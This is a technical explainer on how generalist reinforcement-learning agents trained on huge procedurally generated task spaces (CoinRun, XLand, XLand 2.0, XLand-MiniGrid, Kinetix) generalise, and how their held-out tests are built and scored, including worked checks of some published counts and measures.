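# Generalist agents trained on very large task spaces: how far their behaviour generalises, how this is measured, and what limits it

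## What it means for an agent to generalise across tasks

A generalist agent is a single trained system that can perform many different tasks competently. Most research on such agents uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For much of the field's history, researchers trained an agent on one problem and tested it on the same one. From about 2018, a fast-growing body of work used a harder test, measuring how well agents perform tasks they never met in training. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind greatly extended this approach with XLand, a simulated 3D environment whose building blocks can be combined into far more games than any agent could play. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent followed in 2023, and Kinetix, an environment of two-dimensional physics tasks, in 2024.

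### One episode of reinforcement learning

CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates every level and the player must reach a coin at the far end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a test for learning agents, and it is simple enough to show all the parts of the method.

The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of the level. At each time step it receives an observation, a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on the character. The agent's policy, a neural network, maps what it has observed to one of seven actions, such as jumping or moving right. The game then updates the positions of the character and some of the obstacles. The reward is zero until the character touches the coin, which earns 10 points in the version used for *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020).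 The episode ends when the character reaches the coin, hits an obstacle and dies, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

The return is the total reward over the episode, so here it is either 10 or 0. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step *t* by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below one. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999. A coin at step 100 is then worth about 9.05 points and a coin at step 500 about 6.06, which favours a quick route. During training, the agent plays a very large number of episodes (256 million time steps in their main experiments), and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. This procedure does not directly reward competence on levels outside the training set.

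### A task as a decision process

A task, in the sense used in this field, is one complete problem of this kind. It has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a rule for what earns reward, and a starting situation. Usually the agent does not have access to the full state. A single CoinRun image, for instance, gives no indication of how fast the character is moving, and an agent needs the speed to time its jumps. Cobbe and colleagues got round this by painting two small squares into the corner of the image to encode the velocity. Researchers call a task with such hidden information a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it in one line:

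*M* = (*S*, *A*, *O*, *R*, *T*, *φ*, *p*)

*S*, *A* and *O* are the sets of states, actions and observations. *R* is the reward rule, *T* gives the probability of each next state after an action, *φ* turns a state into an observation, and *p* is the distribution of starting states.

Kirk and colleagues describe many tasks at once by adding a context, a label that stays constant during an episode and determines everything about the task except the available actions. In CoinRun, the context is the seed, the number the program uses to build a level, and there are 2³² possible seeds. To study generalisation, researchers then choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing.

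### What may be new at test time

A test task can differ from the training tasks in its layout, its goal, or its rules or physics, or in all of these when the whole environment is new. An agent's success with one kind of difference is weak evidence that it will succeed with the others.

CoinRun tests whether agents can handle new layouts. The goal is still the coin and jumping works the same way, but the platforms and obstacles are in different places. In the notation above, only *p* changes. The novelty is mild because the same generator produces the training and test levels. Even so, Cobbe and colleagues remark that agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail badly on the eleventh.

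Capture the flag was a new goal for the XLand agent in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which had trained on about 700,000 other games. Two coloured cubes serve as flags, and the agent earns one point for each of the episode's 900 time steps in which both cubes lie on the floor of its own base. An opponent tries to get them onto the floor of the other base. Here *R* has changed, which raises a difficulty that CoinRun does not have, because no policy can pursue a new goal without some indication of what the goal is. XLand therefore includes the goal in the agent's observation, as a combination of simple relations such as one object being on or near another. The combination in capture the flag is new, but the relations also occur in other XLand goals.

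Changes to the rules or physics alter *T*, so familiar actions have unfamiliar results. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made such changes to Atari games by overwriting the game's memory while it ran. In their version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In Pong, the opposing paddle freezes whenever the ball flies towards the agent. They chose changes that mostly make a game easier for people, or at least no harder, but every learning agent they tested scored lower across the set of variations. They also altered colours. Kirk and colleagues classify changes of appearance separately, as changes to *φ*, because the underlying task stays the same.

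A wholly new environment is harder to describe in this notation. The usual definition of a family of tasks, given in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), lets reward, dynamics and starting states vary but holds the space of observations fixed. Kirk and colleagues also assume a fixed set of actions. Two unrelated video games share neither unless someone builds a common interface for them. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues built one for commercial games in *NitroGen* (2026). Their agent receives one colour frame and returns the state of a standard gamepad in every game. They could then train on recordings of more than 1,000 games and hold one game out for testing. *Game-TARS* (2025) likewise reports tests on browser games, the shooter Doom and 3D simulators that were absent from the agent's training.

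Researchers have not studied these cases equally. Of the 55 test environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state, while only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. They explain that rearranging objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics or finding a way to communicate a new goal. The early evidence on generalisation therefore comes more from tests of new layouts than of new goals or dynamics. A test can also combine several kinds of novelty. A held-out XLand task may have a new world, a new game and new co-players at once, so a low score does not show which of them caused it.

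### Three ways of meeting a new task

The score on a new task also depends on what the agent may do before the scoring starts.

In zero-shot generalisation, the agent's weights stay fixed and its first attempt at a task counts. Kirk and colleagues exclude any training on the test tasks and any data from them, but they let the policy use its memory of the current episode. An agent that tries one door, finds it locked and walks to another is therefore still acting zero-shot.

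In-context adaptation extends that memory across several attempts, or trials, while the weights stay fixed. If the agent reached a dead end in its first trial, it can remember this and try something else in the second. Hoppmann and Scholz call systems of this type memory-based learners and include the Adaptive Agent among them. They contrast these with gradient-based learners, which adapt to a new task through a small number of weight updates. To adapt in context, an agent needs a memory and must also learn during training how to use earlier trials.

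Fine-tuning changes the agent's weights by training it further on the new task, and it can involve far more experience than a zero-shot attempt, which lasts one episode. Stooke and colleagues describe 100 million steps as a brief round of fine-tuning because it took about 30 minutes on their hardware. At 900 steps per episode, that is roughly 111,000 episodes.

The same agent can fail by one of these standards and pass by another. In *Kinetix* (2024), a general agent trained on randomly generated physics tasks could not solve two hard locomotion tasks, a hopper and a walker, at the first attempt, but it completed both competently after fine-tuning. An agent trained on them from scratch, with the same limited experience, could not do so consistently. Without this comparison, a high score after fine-tuning might reflect only the extra practice. Earlier training does not always help, however.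 On one task with large obstacles, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than the one trained from scratch.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks. For a policy π,

GenGap(π) = *R*(π, training tasks) − *R*(π, test tasks)

where *R* now stands for the expected return over a whole set of tasks. CoinRun gives a convenient example, because the coin is the only source of reward and the undiscounted return therefore follows the share of levels solved. One of the agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained had only 100 levels to learn from. It solved 99.45% of those levels and 66.79% of unseen ones, a gap of 32.66 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the training levels would have called the game solved.

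An agent can have a small gap between training and test performance and still perform badly. An agent that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. In the CoinRun results, an agent with a small three-layer network, trained on 16,000 levels, scored 89.24% in training and 87.58% on new levels, a gap of 1.66 points. Another agent with a deeper network, trained on 4,000 levels, scored 97.70% and 95.87%, a gap of 1.83 points. The first agent has a slightly smaller gap but fails on about three times as many new levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap to supplement test performance, not on its own.

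The measure also works only if the two sets of tasks are comparable. If the test tasks are easier, the gap can be zero even when the agent fails to generalise. If their rewards are on a different scale, the size of the gap means little. Neither problem is serious in CoinRun, because all levels come from one generator and give the same reward. In a space like XLand, where one game may allow hundreds of points and another only a few, researchers have to put the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

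### Why many trained skills are not enough

The number of games an agent can play does not by itself show that the agent is general, because one network can hold many separate skills. Suppose an agent has trained on 57 Atari games, which look quite unlike one another. A network that identified the game from the first image and then ran one of 57 unrelated routines would score as well on those games as a network that had learned something common to all of them, so the scores could not be used to distinguish the two.

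In a real case close to this example, *IMPALA* (2018) trained one agent, with one set of weights, on all 57 games of the standard Atari collection. The agent's median score was 59.7% on a scale where 100% is human performance. This was a notable result in multi-task learning at the time, because training on one Atari game often harms performance on another. However, the agent was not tested on unseen games, so the result does not show whether it could generalise to new ones.

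Gato, a DeepMind system, covered a wider range of tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to imitate recordings of specialist agents on 604 control tasks, along with text and images. It reached more than half of the expert score on over 450 of the tasks. To test whether this breadth helped with new tasks, they kept four tasks out of training and fine-tuned a smaller version of the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Breadth did not reliably help. Broad pretraining gave the best results on swinging up a pole and on a simulated assembly task, but on a navigation task, pretraining on similar navigation tasks alone did just as well. On the Atari game Boxing, pretraining gave no benefit, and a network with random initial weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one, although the pretraining data included dozens of other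 Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that the images of Boxing differed too much from the rest of the data.

### The question that XLand posed

DeepMind's earlier successes had the same limitation. AlphaZero reached champion level in chess, shogi and Go, but it had to train separately for each game, as DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) points out. In the XLand project, Stooke and colleagues asked whether one agent could be competent across an entire space of tasks after sampling almost none of them. They wanted an agent that failed outright on as few tasks as possible, and they preferred broad ability to excellence in a narrow part of the space.

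XLand's developers estimate that it can express more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games, fewer than one in every 10³¹. Learning a separate routine for each game played would be useless in nearly all the others, so an agent that did well on games drawn from the rest of the space would have to rely on behaviour that carries over from one game to another.

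## How a very large space of tasks is defined

Because nobody could write billions of tasks by hand, designers of a large task space choose a small set of building blocks and write a program that combines them at random under constraints, a method called procedural generation. The blocks determine how tasks can differ, and therefore what a test on unseen tasks can measure. XLand is the best case to begin with because its developers described their blocks in detail and tried to measure the resulting space mathematically.

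### The parts of an XLand task

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the complete starting state of a simulated 3D scene. To build one, Stooke and colleagues fill a rectangular grid with ready-made tiles: flat floor at one of six heights, ramps between levels, and diagonal pieces. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse picks a grid square, chooses a tile for it at random, and adjusts the odds for the remaining squares so that neighbouring tiles fit together. It repeats this until the grid is full. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playable area. The program also stretches the tiles at random and varies the lighting.

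It then adds objects of 12 kinds, one for each combination of three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab), in varying sizes. Unlike the floor, the objects obey simulated physics, so a sphere on a slope will roll down it. Finally, the program places up to three players and gives each a gadget. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds, after which the target reappears at its starting point.

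The game consists of one goal for each player. A player earns a point for every time step in which its goal is met. Each player receives only its own goal, so it can learn an opponent's goal only by watching that opponent.

The co-players are the policies that control the other players, and they can change what the agent should do even when the world and the game stay the same. Suppose the agent and a co-player each have the goal of holding either a purple sphere or a yellow one. If the co-player picks up the purple sphere and runs off with it, the agent may do best to fetch the yellow one. If the co-player instead hunts for the agent and tags it on sight, the agent may first need to hide or tag the co-player.

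The whole space is the set of all such combinations:

*X* = *W* × ⋃ₙ (*G*ⁿ × Πⁿ⁻¹)

Here *W* is the set of worlds, *G* the set of goals, Π the set of policies and *n* the number of players. The multiplication signs mean that a task takes one item from each set, and the union sign ⋃ means that any number of players is allowed. A two-player task therefore has one world, two goals and one co-player policy. In the notation of the previous section, the world fixes the starting state and the agent's own goal fixes the reward rule *R*. The co-players become part of *T*, the rule for how the state changes, because to the agent their actions are part of how the world changes. The physics engine, the controls, the camera and the agent's body are the same in every task.

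### Goals as logical formulas

XLand's goals are built from simple statements that are true or false at any moment, such as near(yellow sphere, purple cube). Each statement gives one of four relations between two things. "Near" means at most one metre apart, in a world where players are 1.65 metres tall. "On" means that an object or player is touching the top of a floor of a given colour, and "hold" means that a player is carrying an object. "See" means that something appears in a player's field of view or, for two objects, that nothing blocks the straight line between their centres.

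Stooke and colleagues list 212 facts: 18 about holding, 54 about nearness, 74 about seeing and 66 about floors. None of them mentions slabs, so the goals refer to only nine of the 12 kinds of object.

A goal joins these facts with "and", "or" and "not". It offers one or more options, and each option is a list of facts that must all hold at once. One example is:

(hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere))
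or (near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

Logicians call this layout disjunctive normal form, and any formula made from "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten in it. It also makes the reward easy to compute. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, an option's value is the smallest among its facts, and the reward is the largest among the options. A player that holds the purple sphere but stands far from the yellow one gets min(1, 0) = 0 from the first option. The second option also requires being near the yellow sphere, so its value is 0 too, and the reward at that time step is 0.

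Hide and seek needs only one fact:

Seeker's goal: see(me, opponent)
Hider's goal: not see(opponent, me)

Each goal is written from its player's point of view, so "opponent" in the hider's goal means the seeker. One player scores whenever the other does not. The goals contain nothing about walls, corners or running away, and whether these help depends on the world.

The same language can express a game with more strategy. In XRPS, a version of rock-paper-scissors, each player can choose to hold a yellow, purple or black sphere. Holding yellow earns reward unless the opponent is holding yellow or purple. Holding purple earns reward unless the opponent is holding purple or black, and holding black does unless the opponent is holding black or yellow. Each colour is therefore beaten by one other, so a player benefits from watching what the opponent is holding.

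### Exploration difficulty and competitiveness

To compare games, Stooke and colleagues list every combination of true and false that the relevant facts can take and check who would score in each. One of their examples is a two-player game in which player 1 wants to hold a yellow sphere and player 2 wants to be near a yellow pyramid. Two facts give four possible states:

| Player 1 holds the sphere | Player 2 is near the pyramid | Who scores |
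|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Player 1 |
| No | Yes | Player 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Exploration difficulty is the share of states in which nobody scores, here 1/4. Competitiveness is the share of the remaining states in which at least one player gets no reward. Two of the three remaining states reward only one player, so competitiveness here is 2/3. It is 0 in a game where both players want to bring the same pyramid and sphere together. Hide and seek has a competitiveness of 1, and its exploration difficulty is 0 because somebody always scores.

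These numbers depend only on the formulas, not on how hard it is to make a fact true. The four states above count equally, as if each player succeeded half the time by chance. In an actual world, the sphere might lie on a ledge that a beginner never reaches, and the first row of the table could then describe nearly the whole episode. Hide and seek has an exploration difficulty of 0, but an agent can still find it hard because its opponent may be the one scoring the whole time.

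Not all of the published values agree with the definitions. In a one-cube version of capture the flag, each player wants the black cube on its own floor and off the other player's. Nobody scores in two of the four states, when the cube is on neither floor or on both, so the exploration difficulty should be 1/2, but the paper gives 1/4. The paper also gives 1/4 for XRPS, which is correct if a player can hold only one sphere at a time. Each player then holds either nothing or one of three spheres, which makes 16 states, and nobody scores in the four where both players hold nothing or the same colour.

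A third measure, balance, is intended to show whether the rules favour one player. It is the highest cooperativeness (one minus competitiveness) that a game can reach by swapping the colours of the objects in its goals, on the grounds that a purple sphere should be no harder to hold than a yellow one. The paper's example for this measure also has a problem. The paper gives hide and seek a balance of 1/3, but the game's goals mention no objects, so swapping colours cannot change them and the balance should be 0.

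Stooke and colleagues used these measures to generate games, because combining facts at random almost never produced a fully competitive one. Their search procedure starts from a random game and tries small edits, such as adding a "not", removing a fact, or copying an option from the other player's goal. It keeps the edit that brings the game closest to the desired competitiveness and balance, then repeats the process. Without this search, the space would still contain games like hide and seek, but they would hardly ever be sampled.

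### What "vast, smooth and diverse" means

Stooke and colleagues wanted a task space that is vast, smooth and diverse. A vast space contains too many tasks to cover. In a smooth space, a small change to a task changes its properties only slightly, so an agent that has learned one task has a good chance of finding another just beyond it to train on. In a diverse space, enough small changes can produce a completely different task.

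Small changes can be defined using the distance between two goals, which is the share of states in which one goal gives reward and the other does not. "Hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the yellow sphere while near the pyramid" differ in one state out of four, when the player holds the sphere but is far from the pyramid. Their distance is therefore 1/4. Two goals that always give the same reward have distance 0, even if their wording differs. The distance between two games is the average of the distances between their players' goals.

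This distance does not measure how similar the required behaviour is. Any two independent facts disagree in half of the four states. "Hold the yellow sphere" is therefore at distance 1/2 from both "hold the purple sphere", which takes the same skill, and "see the opponent", which takes a different one.

Stooke and colleagues tested the smoothness of the game space with an experiment and a proof. In the experiment, they made 1,000 variants of one game by editing one of its goals, and found that exploration difficulty and competitiveness changed gradually as the distance from the original game grew. The proof is meant to show that exploration difficulty never changes by more than the distance between two games, but this bound is slightly too strong as printed. Suppose player 1's goal changes from *A* to "*A* and *B*", while player 2's goal is "*A* and *B*" throughout. Nobody scores in two of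 the four states before the change and in three after it, so exploration difficulty rises by 1/4. The distance between the two games, averaged over both players, is only 1/8. The bound holds if the distance is multiplied by the number of players, and that is enough for the space to count as smooth.

The guarantee is weaker for competitiveness. If exploration difficulty stays fixed at *k*, competitiveness can change by up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the distance between the old and new goals. In a game where nobody scores in 90% of states, that factor is 10, so a small change to the goal could turn a cooperative game into a competitive one.

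Stooke and colleagues used a different test for worlds. They took worlds of 9 by 9 tiles and edited each up to 30 times, moving tiles or changing floor heights. They then compared the change in the height map with the change in the lengths of the shortest paths between all pairs of tiles. They also used resistance distance, a measure from circuit theory that takes every route between two points into account. The change in paths stayed below a limit that grew in proportion to the change in heights, which they read as evidence of smoothness. They also took the data as evidence of diversity, because a few edits sometimes altered a world's paths a great deal.

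The evidence for smoothness therefore concerns the descriptions of tasks more than what an agent has to do in them. Removing one ramp barely affects the height map or the average path, but it can put the only yellow sphere out of reach. Stooke and colleagues also describe co-player policies as smoothly variable, but they don't measure this. As evidence that the games are diverse, they give a theorem that changing one player's rewards can move competitiveness to any desired value, and examples ranging from fetching an object to XRPS.

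### How many worlds and games there are

Stooke and colleagues report more than 10¹⁶ layouts for worlds of 9 by 9 tiles. This is a lower bound, because a valid layout must let players walk between any two points of a large region, which makes an exact count difficult. They considered only every second tile, which leaves a 5-by-5 grid with six possible heights per tile, or 6²⁵ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. In a random sample of 200,000 of these, about 0.07% were fully connected. The tiles in between can always be filled with ramps and floor, so each connected grid yields at least one valid world.

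Multiplying the two numbers gives 2.0 × 10¹⁶. The paper describes its figure of 10¹⁶ as corrected for the eight rotations and reflections of a square, but dividing the product by eight gives only 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The true number may still be much larger. The corresponding upper bound, which allows any tile anywhere, is about 10¹⁴⁰. All of these figures exclude the positions of objects and players.

The estimate of more than 10³⁷ two-player games, composed of more than 10¹⁸ goals, comes from a theorem about the number *N* of games that differ in who gets rewarded and when. With *a* facts, *o* options per goal, *c* facts per option and *n* players, the theorem states:

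(1/*n*!) × [(1/*o*!) × ∏ᵢ C(*a*/2 − *i*·*c*, *c*) × 2ᶜ]ⁿ ≤ *N* ≤ C(*a*, *c*)ⁿ·ᵒ

C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*, and ∏ᵢ multiplies the terms from *i* = 1 to *o*. The lower bound counts only goals in which no fact occurs twice. It halves *a* because *a* counts a fact and its negation as two items, and the factor 2ᶜ then allows each chosen fact to appear with or without "not". The upper bound counts every formula that can be written, including different formulas with the same meaning.

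The paper's example has 200 facts, three options and three facts per option. For the lower bound, the numbers of combinations are C(97, 3) = 147,440, C(94, 3) = 134,044 and C(91, 3) = 121,485. Multiplying each by 8, then multiplying the results together and dividing by 3!, gives 2.0 × 10¹⁷ goals. Squaring this for two players and halving it gives 2.1 × 10³⁴ games. The upper bound is 1,313,400⁶, or 5.1 × 10³⁶, so by the theorem, the total is below 10³⁷ with the numbers given in the text.

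The result depends on what one counts as a fact:

| Facts counted | Lower bound on games | Upper bound on games |
|---|---|---|
| 200, as in the paper's example | 2.1 × 10³⁴ | 5.1 × 10³⁶ |
| 212, as in the paper's full list | 6.5 × 10³⁴ | 1.5 × 10³⁷ |
| 424, the full list plus negations | 3.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁴² |

The upper bound for 212 facts matches the published 10³⁷, and the corresponding number of goals is 3.8 × 10¹⁸. An upper bound cannot support the words "more than", but the third row can. The theorem's lower bound assumes that *a* includes negations, which the list of 212 leaves out, so 424 is arguably the right number to use. If so, the claim is true and even conservative. The appendix repeats the theorem with an extra exponent in the lower bound. This is a misprint, because the proof does not produce that exponent, and including it would raise the lower bound above 10¹⁰⁶, far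 above the upper bound.

The discrepancy matters little in practice, since even on the lowest count an agent trains on only about one game in 3 × 10²⁸.

### Why the number of tasks is not the number of skills

An agent may not need a very large number of abilities to play a very large number of games. For example, all of CoinRun's roughly four billion possible levels require running and jumping towards a coin.

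Some of XLand's games differ only in colour. The three colours can be rearranged in six ways for each of the three shapes that goals mention, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 recolourings. A single game can therefore have up to 216 versions that count as separate games but require the same behaviour from an agent that can tell the colours apart. Stooke and colleagues say that colour should have a negligible effect on a task's difficulty.

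Most of the size comes from raising a smaller number to a power. With 200 facts, there are about 1.3 million ways to pick the three facts for one option. Three options per goal raise this number to the third power, and two players raise it to the sixth. But a player only has to satisfy one of its options to score, so an agent that could carry out any of the 1.3 million options would get some reward in all of the roughly 10¹⁸ goals made from them, at least where an opponent did not prevent it. It would need only one further skill, judging which option is easiest and when to switch. The options are themselves variations on four relations.

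Many goals in the count are also too easy or impossible. If each fact is as likely to appear with "not" as without it, one option in eight consists entirely of negated facts, for example that the player is not holding a cube, not near a pyramid and not on the blue floor. About a third of goals with three options then contain at least one such option, since 1 − (7/8)³ ≈ 0.33. In many worlds such an option is true from the first step, so a player can score by standing still. Other goals are impossible because the theorem assumes that every fact can be made true independently of the others. A cube cannot rest on two floors at opposite ends of the world, so some of the formulas can never give any reward.

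The number of games can also understate variety, because it leaves out the worlds. Being near a purple sphere requires nothing if the player starts next to it. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search for it, and if it is rolling down a slope, the player has to intercept it or freeze it. Neither the number of games nor the number of worlds measures this variety, and neither does their product, since most game-world pairs will resemble many others. Developers can learn more about an agent's range from tests that each target a particular ability.

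### XLand 2.0: rules that transform objects

In the original XLand, players cannot change an object's shape or colour. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, introduces XLand 2.0, which removes this limit by adding production rules. The team used it to train the Adaptive Agent. Each rule has a condition, such as near(yellow sphere, black cube), and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the new objects replace the ones in the condition.

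A task can hide its rules from the player in three ways. It may reveal only that a rule exists, it may conceal one of the objects wherever that object occurs in the rules, or it may name the objects but conceal the relation between them that triggers the rule. In one example task, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys the ingredients if the player brings the wrong pair together. The player cannot know in advance which combination is right, so it has to experiment and remember the result. A task can therefore run for several trials, with the world reset after each.

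The program generates a single-player task by working backwards from a goal, adding one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. The world starts with the ingredients for the first rule and up to ten distractors, which are objects that have no use in the sequence. The program also adds dead-end rules, which can consume a necessary object and produce only distractors. An agent that tries every combination may therefore make the task unsolvable until the next trial.

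The goals became simpler. Each is now a single relation or its negation, with no "and" or "or", because a chain of rules can require several steps and different rules can offer different routes. Relations involving floors were also removed, and designers can use immovable objects as landmarks instead. A new relation, "touching", requires two things to be within a millimetre of each other. The study's multi-player tasks are all cooperative games for two players, although the system keeps the original's co-players.

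The team estimates at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, assuming four shapes, three colours, seven relations including negations, up to five rules with up to three new objects each, seven ways of hiding information and at most 20 objects in the scene. On a plain reading, these assumptions allow about 12 million forms of a single rule and more than 10³⁵ combinations of five rules. As with the original XLand, most of the total comes from combining a few parts repeatedly, so it is no better a measure of distinct skills than XLand's count.

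### XLand-MiniGrid: the same idea on a grid

DeepMind did not release XLand, and training the Adaptive Agent took about five weeks. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open-source version that moves the rules and goals of XLand 2.0 to a flat grid. The agent sees only the part of the grid around it and can step forward, turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or toggle something such as a door. Because the simulation is so simple, a single graphics processor can run millions of steps per second.

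In one example from Nikulin and colleagues, the goal is to have a red circle next to a green circle, but there is no red circle at the start. The agent can make one by putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which replaces both with a red circle. It then has to carry the red circle to the green one. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, another rule applies and the task can no longer be solved in that trial. In their experiments, the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal, although users can choose to reveal them. In XLand 2.0, by contrast, the agent always receives its goal.

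Each task is a tree with the goal at its root. The branches trace back through the rules that produce the objects needed for the goal, then through the rules that produce those objects' ingredients. The world starts with only the objects at the ends of the branches, plus distractors. There are ten colours and seven types of tile, and a task can have up to 18 rules. Nikulin and colleagues published four collections of increasing variety, each with one million rule sets, and larger versions of the two most varied, with three million each. Because the collections are fixed, different research groups can train on the same tasks, which is not possible with XLand.

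The grid removes most of the physical difficulty. Objects do not roll or fall, and "near" means being on a neighbouring tile. To save time, the program checks the rule for nearness only when the agent puts something down. A high score on this version therefore indicates that an agent can discover and remember rules, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent perceives or moves in three dimensions.

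### Kinetix: one goal and many bodies

*Kinetix* takes nearly the opposite approach, keeping the goal fixed and varying the physical system that the agent has to control. In every task, a green shape must touch a blue one and avoid any red ones. Touching blue ends the episode with a reward of 1, and touching red ends it with −1. To help agents learn, *Kinetix* also gives a small reward for reducing the distance between green and blue.

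The building blocks are circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters. A joint connects two shapes, either rigidly or so that they can turn, and a turning joint may have a motor. A thruster pushes the shape it is attached to. The agent operates every motor and thruster in the scene. A designer can use these parts to build a walking robot, a gripper, a car that must jump a gap or a pinball table. Shapes can also differ in density, friction and bounciness.

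*Kinetix* sorts its tasks into three sizes. A small task has up to five polygons, two circles, one joint and one thruster. A large task has up to 12 polygons, four circles, six joints and two thrusters. Four of the polygons are always the floor, the ceiling and the two walls. Tasks with more parts are usually harder.

A program builds each random task by adding shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to a shape already there. It makes sure the task has exactly one green shape and one blue shape, and at least one motor or thruster, and it tries to avoid shapes that overlap at the start. It then runs the task with all controls switched off and discards it if the green shape reaches the blue one anyway. It does not check whether a task can be solved, because in most cases the only way to tell is to find a solution. The developers leave unsolvable tasks for the training procedure to filter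 out. They do not attempt a count of tasks like XLand's, which would mean little here because positions, sizes and masses can vary continuously.

The agent normally receives the position, speed and physical properties of every part, so nothing relevant is hidden and it needs no memory. One policy could therefore, in principle, be optimal on every solvable task in the space. This is impossible in XLand, where two worlds may look the same from the starting point but have the yellow sphere behind different walls.

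### What each design holds constant

Each space varies some parts of a task and fixes others, and training in it does not reward an agent for learning to handle changes in the fixed parts.

| Space | Held constant | Varied | Outside its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | Body, controls, physics, behaviour of objects | Layout, goals, co-players | New bodies, objects that combine into others |
| XLand 2.0 | Body, controls, basic physics | Layout, simple goals, co-players, transformation rules | New bodies, "and" and "or" within one goal |
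| XLand-MiniGrid | Body, controls, movement on a grid | Layout, goals, transformation rules | Rolling, falling, throwing, fine motor control |
| Kinetix | Goal, two dimensions, full information | Body, controls, obstacles, physical properties | New goals, searching, opponents with their own goals |

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues criticise XLand on these grounds. They point out that all its tasks put the same kind of agent into a world, and they doubt that XLand could represent any of a selection of their own test tasks, including walking robots and pinball. They consider *Kinetix* more expressive because it can represent almost any problem with rigid bodies in two dimensions, though they call this view subjective. They also object that XLand's code is not public, so other researchers cannot use it, and that XLand-MiniGrid reduces XLand to a grid.

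An XLand agent always walks, looks and grabs in the same way, so its results cannot show whether it could learn to control a different machine. *Kinetix*, however, has no equivalent of XLand's hide and seek, because it has no second player and no way to reward staying out of sight. It also cannot reward an agent for keeping something in place, such as holding a ball off the floor for two minutes, because the episode ends when green and blue shapes first touch. Neither space contains the other, so which is more expressive depends on whether one cares more about the variety of bodies or the variety of goals.

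## How held-out tasks are chosen and scored

Researchers cannot train or test an agent on all 10³⁴ games, so a test set for a very large task space is a tiny sample chosen by its designers. The designers also need a way to compare agents across thousands of tasks that give very different amounts of reward. The final XLand agent, for example, reached a median score of 112%, and readers need to know how the test tasks were chosen and how scores were made comparable to interpret that number.

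### XLand's generated test set

Fully competitive games rarely arise by chance, so Stooke and colleagues sorted games into groups by competitiveness and balance, with separate groups for the extreme values, and took the same number of test games from each. Within each group, they took equal numbers of games for each number of options and facts. Each goal has at most three options, each option has at most three facts, and each game uses at most six different facts, so a person can understand the games quickly. The researchers left out games in which the agent's goal is always true or always false, because every policy earns the same reward in these.

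The test worlds came from a separate training run in which an agent practised one task, getting near a yellow cube. The pool of worlds for this run at first held only a single open room. At intervals, the program altered a copy of a world from the pool and let the agent play it 100 times. The copy joined the pool if the agent earned reward at least once but in fewer than half of the episodes, and worlds that became too easy were removed. As the agent improved, the worlds gained longer paths, forks and narrow ledges. Stooke and colleagues drew evenly from early and late stages of this run to get a range from easy to hard. They added some worlds with features that seldom arose by chance, such as a central island or a narrow doorway between two areas. Because the procedure judged difficulty only for an agent looking for an object, it did not select worlds that were hard to hide in or to defend.

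Seven policies serve as co-players. One never moves, one acts at random, and the others are agents from earlier in the project that had trained on simpler versions of the test tasks or on parts of the task space. The test set has 1,678 world-game pairs, and the agent plays each pair with each of the seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. In 3,356 of these, the co-player stands still or acts at random, so it offers no deliberate opposition.

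Because this set is balanced, a result on it describes how an agent performs on the kinds of game the designers chose to represent, not its average performance across XLand. Estimating that average would require reweighting the results, but Stooke and colleagues had no natural weights to use, since nobody needs an agent to play XLand's games in any particular proportion.

They also built a validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs in the same way. During training, they used it to decide which agents to copy and which to replace, so a high validation score partly reflects that selection. They reported their results on the test set.

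### How new a held-out task is

The training tasks come from much the same generator as the test tasks, so the designers had to keep them apart. In the main text, Stooke and colleagues write that they kept the validation set a certain distance from the test set, but they don't give the distance. In the appendix, they describe only a check for matches, which rejects a new training game if it matches a test or validation game, even after a change of colours, and rejects a new world if it matches a held-out world. If that was the whole rule, an agent could train on holding a yellow sphere near a purple cube and be tested on holding a yellow sphere near a purple pyramid.

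The check matters most for simple games. With 212 facts and their negations, there are 424 single-fact goals, and about 180,000 ways to give one to each of two players. An agent that played 700,000 games, many of them simple, would probably have met a good number of these pairs in training if nothing had prevented it. Among games with three options for each player, a training game would almost never match a held-out one by chance.

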